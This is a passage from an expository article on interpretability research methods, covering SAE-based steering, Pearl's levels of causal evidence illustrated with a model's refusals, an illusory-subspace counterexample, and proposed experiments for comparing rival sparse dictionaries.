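Correlation also makes steering scores harder to interpret. Adding a difference-in-means vector for "baseball" may also add stadiums and American cities, and the method could score higher with a judge because it moves several features at once. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents tend to steer better when their directions resemble those of linear probes. This is plausible, since a detector usually has a large component along the direction it detects, but the resemblance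 doesn't show that steering with a latent will leave other features unchanged.

### Which claim each test supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in one particular case. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

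| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusals | A classifier can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the network uses that information |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The edit affects refusals on the prompts tested | Whether this is the model's own mechanism, and whether the edit works on new prompts |
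| On one prompt, a certain change would have led to a refusal | The edit would have worked in that case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

An interpretability researcher can edit a network and rerun the same prompt, which no psychologist can do with a pupil. But Joshi and colleagues point out that a counterfactual also requires deciding what to hold fixed. If a researcher removes one component and another compensates, the output may not change even though the network normally uses the first.

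They also examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. The count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", so it is better evidence of loose language than of wrong results.

An edit can even succeed through a route that the network never uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues that can be illustrated with two coordinates. The first coordinate is 1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but the later layers don't use it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, and the network computes its answer elsewhere.

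If we take an input with the activation (1, 0) and replace its value along (0.71, 0.71) with the value from an input with the activation (−1, 0), the edited activation is (0, −1). The output can change because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Swapping either coordinate alone would have had no effect on the output. The diagonal direction therefore predicts and controls the answer even though the network doesn't use it.

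### A test between rival dictionaries

Much of the existing evidence, such as the removal of background concepts from CLIP, cannot distinguish between dictionaries that divide the same space differently. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right group of directions, but that editing a specific piece of knowledge requires the right individual ones. A stronger test therefore has to change one latent at a time and check that its neighbours stay the same.

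A researcher can describe the same edit in several ways. Suppose one dictionary has separate latents for colours and shapes, and another has a latent for each combination. Turning a blue square red means replacing "blue" with "red" in the first dictionary and "blue square" with "red square" in the second. The researcher can test which description fits the network better by applying the same edit to other shapes. If the network represents colour separately, an edit worked out on squares should also turn a blue circle red, without changing the model's answers about shape. It should even work on a shape that was never blue or red in the text used to train the SAE. If the network stores each combination in an unrelated direction, there is no reason to expect the edit to work on other shapes.

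For a fair comparison, the two dictionaries should have similar reconstruction errors and L0, and the researchers should write down each one's predictions before making any edits. They should use latent values that occur naturally, include random edits of the same size, and measure unintended changes as carefully as intended ones. They should also make two edits together, such as changing both colour and shape, to see whether the effects combine as predicted. Repeating the test on a different kind of text would show whether a dictionary had only learned which properties occurred together in the original text.

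One failed edit would not refute a dictionary, because a backup route might have hidden the effect. But if one dictionary consistently made better predictions across many new combinations, that would be good evidence that it is closer to the units the network uses. If both predicted the edits equally well, the experiment would give no reason to prefer either.
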